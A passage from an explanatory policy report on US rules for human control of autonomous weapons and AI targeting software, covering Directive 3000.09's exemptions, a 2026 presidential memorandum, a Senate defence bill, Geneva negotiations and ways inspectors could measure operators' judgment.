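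### Weapons that skip the senior review

Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, if nobody intends to use them in an autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by attacking objects such as missiles in urgent or massed attacks.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels by attacking objects.
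- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably qualify for an exemption, so the three officials might never review the weapon involved in some of the best-documented accidents. It would still have to meet the requirements for testing, interfaces, training and legal review. The exemption makes sense for a ship's gun firing at missiles over an empty sea, but it is harder to justify for a battery that friendly aircraft fly past thousands of times, because an operator's few seconds of supervision are then the main protection against a misclassified track.

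The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver is therefore most likely to apply in wartime, when a review would be most useful.

Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, confirmed before its release that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review. The rule was then about ten years old. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that required the review, or perhaps the services had designed theirs to fit the exemptions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons after the revision.

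The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists laws that require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver and to report each year, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These reports could show whether officials ever reject a weapon, but not how operators use the approved ones, unless Congress asked for that too.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal problems and complained that the revision kept the basic structure of the 2012 text. The criticism is fair if the aim is to ban some weapons. But the directive is fairly demanding as a procedure for building weapons that operators can understand, at least for the weapons it covers.

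### Targeting software outside the directive

The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that identify possible targets and point them out to an operator. The directive may therefore cover a target-identification program when it runs on a weapon system but not when it runs elsewhere.

In the earlier example of the lorry carrying water pipes, the directive's requirements for interfaces, training and testing apply if the software that labels the lorry a rocket launcher is on an armed drone. They probably do not apply if the software is on a server at headquarters and an officer acts on the label by sending a piloted aircraft to bomb the lorry, although the error and the danger to the people inside are the same.

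CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that commands weapons. The definition would cover any "agent" that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Bondar and Mande argue that the decision to strike increasingly happens in software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to drones, so a rule that applies only to the drone doesn't cover that decision.

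Bondar and Mande's definition would cover a program that directs a swarm by itself. It would not clearly cover Lavender or Maven, because a person approves the attack in both cases. They also write that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That is far broader and might include a program that translates intercepted phone calls.

To close the gap, the rule would have to cover software that recommends targets, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The House bill on targeting software would do this. Sending every planning tool to three senior officials for review would probably overwhelm them. The Pentagon could instead apply the directive's requirements for interfaces, training and testing to such software, and reserve the senior review for weapons that attack without human approval.

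Some rules already apply to decision-support software. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive reproduces, require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with any AI, and the law of war applies to every strike. But the ethical principles are even more general than the clause on human judgment, and the directive's reviewers do not check whether headquarters staff follow them.

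### The update Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year to keep up with AI.

To justify moving faster, the memorandum says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and that competitors are developing autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that AI can protect American troops and make attacks more precise, which would spare civilians. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises "responsible use" alongside faster adoption.

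Another aim is to stop any company from disabling or restricting AI that the military depends on. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude had begun only a few months earlier.

There is a good case for annual reviews, because without frequent revision a rule about autonomous weapons may regulate equipment that armies no longer buy. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months.

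The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An officer who reviews strikes afterward and has engineers adjust the software has done both. This may make later attacks more accurate, but it comes too late to prevent mistaken deaths in the strikes under review. The definition covers AI throughout the national security agencies, including systems unrelated to weapons, so it need not replace the directive's clause. But if the new directive relied on this definition instead, people would no longer be required to exercise judgment before an attack.

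It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new directive or what it might require of operators. Vincent's report on the Autonomous Warfare Command, published three months after the deadline, does not mention it. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain its reasons, so Congress should know whether the directive has changed, even if the public does not.

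A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He worried that a rushed update would cut safeguards and testing, and that American troops, allied forces or local civilians would die as a result.

He also made the strategic argument that the United States depends on other countries for bases and overflight rights, which a host government might withdraw if an American weapon killed its citizens. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. This objection may persuade the Pentagon more than a moral one, because it concerns the military's ability to fight.

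Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by the recommendations of decision-support systems. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys drones for the Pentagon, had staff whose job was to reduce harm to civilians. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him the following week, but his deadline had not yet passed.

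Horowitz was less concerned about the update. He trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, since unreliable ones are no use to them. But reliability is not the only issue, since the missiles at Minab apparently hit the building officers had aimed them at. Gallego's fears may prove wrong, because he was objecting to a text that nobody outside the Pentagon had seen, and the memorandum itself calls for "rigorous" testing. His argument about timing is stronger, because 90 days is very little time to find out how a change in testing or review would affect operators.

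### What Congress might put into law

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that includes provisions on human control. Their main advantage is that only Congress could change them once they became law, while the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Liang reports that the committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added features that every covered system must have. Besides letting operators supervise and stop it, a system would need a fail-safe that allows manual control and would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

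The bill would also write the existing senior review into law, create the repository for failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. According to NOTUS, it would prohibit the military from planning attacks with AI unless the plans incorporate appropriate human judgment. That would extend the standard to some decision-support software, though the bill does not explain what appropriate human judgment involves.

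The requirement for supervision could conflict with the committee's wish to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Armies want drones that keep flying after jamming cuts the radio link, when nobody can supervise them. Lawyers would have to decide whether allowing supervision while the link works is enough. If it is, most existing drones would comply, but a stricter reading would exclude many of the weapons the committee wants the Pentagon to use.

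The provisions were not yet law in early December 2026. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was still deciding what to include in the annual defence bill, so negotiators could change or remove the committee's text.

### What governments have agreed

The broadest international commitment is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. It covers military AI in general, while the directive covers only weapons. The declaration is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

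Talks on binding rules have moved slowly because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, which lets a single state block an agreement. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, the Science Diplomat reported. Experts have two years to draft the rules, but the conference did not decide whether they would be legally binding.

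That was a compromise between governments that want very different things:

- **Supporters of a ban.** About 30 countries have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before they come into wide use, as have some 165 non-governmental organisations.
- **Supporters of meaningful human control.** This group overlaps with the first, and 42 states backed the phrase in a joint statement in 2025.
- **The United States.** It does not support a ban, and has argued since 2018 that automatic target selection can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. In Geneva it proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement.
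- **Russia.** It has also resisted binding rules, and wants each state to decide what form human control should take.

These differences help explain why the text that the expert group adopted in September does not specify how much control or judgment is necessary.

The expert group's draft wording also addresses automation bias, whereas most rules deal with the machine or the decision and not with how the machine affects the person deciding. A duty to reduce automation bias means little unless an army measures the bias before and after it changes the training or the screen.

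The Cove identifies three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, including Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement", all based on the same law. Allies in a joint operation might agree more easily on measurements than on these phrases, because a measurement such as ninety seconds means the same thing under every policy.

An international inspector would have a much harder job than a national one. Inspectors can count missile silos from the air, but a drone that needs approval for each attack can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. To tell them apart, an inspector would need the code, the operating procedures and the records of past attacks. Armies keep all of these secret, so for the foreseeable future most checking will have to happen inside each country.

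### What an inspector could measure

Some of the requirements can be tested. The table covers the directive, the Senate committee's bill and the UN draft, and gives one possible measure of compliance for each.

| Requirement | What an inspector could measure | What is still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stay within the intended time and area (directive) | Share of trial attacks that stay inside the limits or stop | Little |
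| Operators understand the screen (directive) | How often trained operators correctly predict what the system will do next | The pass mark |
| Operators can stop an attack (bill) | Seconds from decision to abort, with and without jamming | How fast is fast enough |
| Training enables judgment (directive) | Share of planted errors that operators catch | The pass mark |
| Systems record how they selected targets (bill) | Whether an outsider can reconstruct a selection from the log | What the log must include about people |
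| The Pentagon collects incidents and near misses (bill) | Share of staged incidents that a unit reports | What counts as an incident |
| States address automation bias (UN draft) | How much wrong advice lowers reviewers' accuracy | How much of a drop is tolerable |
| People exercise "appropriate" judgment (directive and bill) | Nothing directly | Almost everything |

An inspector could test the screen at little expense by showing the tactical director of a Patriot battalion a display with the batteries in automatic mode and asking what would happen if a launcher became ready. If directors often gave the wrong answer, the interface or the training would fail the test, regardless of what was in the manual.

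The inspector could measure automation bias by giving two similar groups of reviewers the same images and showing the program's labels to only one group. If the reviewers without labels correctly identified 80 of 100 civilian lorries, and those who saw the same lorries labelled "launcher" identified only 55, the wrong labels would account for 25 more mistakes. The army could repeat the test after redesigning the screen to see whether that number falls.

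**Time per decision** is easy to record, but averages can be misleading. Suppose a rule requires an average review of six minutes. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each of nine targets and 55 and a half minutes on a tenth would meet it. An inspector would need the time for each target and a record of what the officer opened on the screen. Very short times are the most informative because they can show that a full review was impossible, as when an officer spends 20 seconds on a target with three minutes of video.

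**Override rates**, the share of recommendations that people reject, are ambiguous too. A rate close to zero could mean that the program is excellent or that nobody checks its recommendations. If commanders set a minimum rate, staff could meet it by rejecting targets at random. The rate is most useful as a warning. If a unit rejected 12 per cent of recommendations in March and 1 per cent in April, with the same software and the same kind of targets, an inspector should find out what had changed for the reviewers.

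**Planted errors** come closer to measuring judgment because the inspector knows the right answer, but the test must include enough of them to distinguish good crews from weak ones. Suppose the pass mark is 70 per cent, and in the long run one crew catches 80 per cent of errors and another catches 50 per cent. The table shows each crew's chance of passing, assuming the errors are independent and equally difficult to catch.

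| Planted errors | Needed to pass | Good crew passes | Poor crew passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 17% |
| 40 | 28 | 96% | Less than 1% |

With ten errors in the test, about one poor crew in six would pass and one good crew in eight would fail. With 40, the test distinguishes good crews from poor ones well. The inspector would also have to include correct recommendations, or a crew could get full marks by rejecting everything. The crew should not know when it is being tested.

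**Logs** would help investigators after an attack, but the Senate bill would require records of how the machine selected the target, not of what the operator did. Such a log could show that the drone's software had matched the lorry's shape to a launcher, but it would not have to show whether the operator watched the video, asked another unit or approved the strike within two seconds. A log meant to test human control should also record those things, along with the source and date of each fact on the screen.

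**Incident reports** cover only what the rules define as an incident. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". At Minab, officers probably did intend to hit the building, because their records listed it as military. A lawyer could argue that the strike counts because they never intended to hit a school, or that it doesn't because the weapon hit its intended target and nothing malfunctioned. Under the second reading, a repository would leave out the cases in which human review had failed. To include them, the bill would have to state that an approved attack on a mistaken target is an incident.

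A low number of reports is also hard to interpret, since a careless unit may file fewer than a careful one. Inspectors could stage a few near misses during exercises and count how many the unit reports.

Compliance with several central phrases cannot yet be tested, including "appropriate levels of human judgment", "acceptable levels" of unintended attacks, "context-appropriate human involvement" and the UN text's "control and human judgment". An inspector can measure how long an officer took or how many errors a crew caught, but cannot tell from these phrases whether the result was too low.

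The United States argues that the right level of judgment depends on the situation. That is a good reason not to set one number for all weapons, but it doesn't rule out setting a number for each. The officials who approve a weapon before fielding could write down what its crews must achieve. For a program that nominates vehicles in towns as targets, they might require reviewers to catch 70 per cent of planted errors. For a ship's missile defence, they might require the crew to recognise a friendly aircraft and stop the system within five seconds. They would need to set these figures before the trials, or they might be tempted to declare whatever the crews achieved appropriate.
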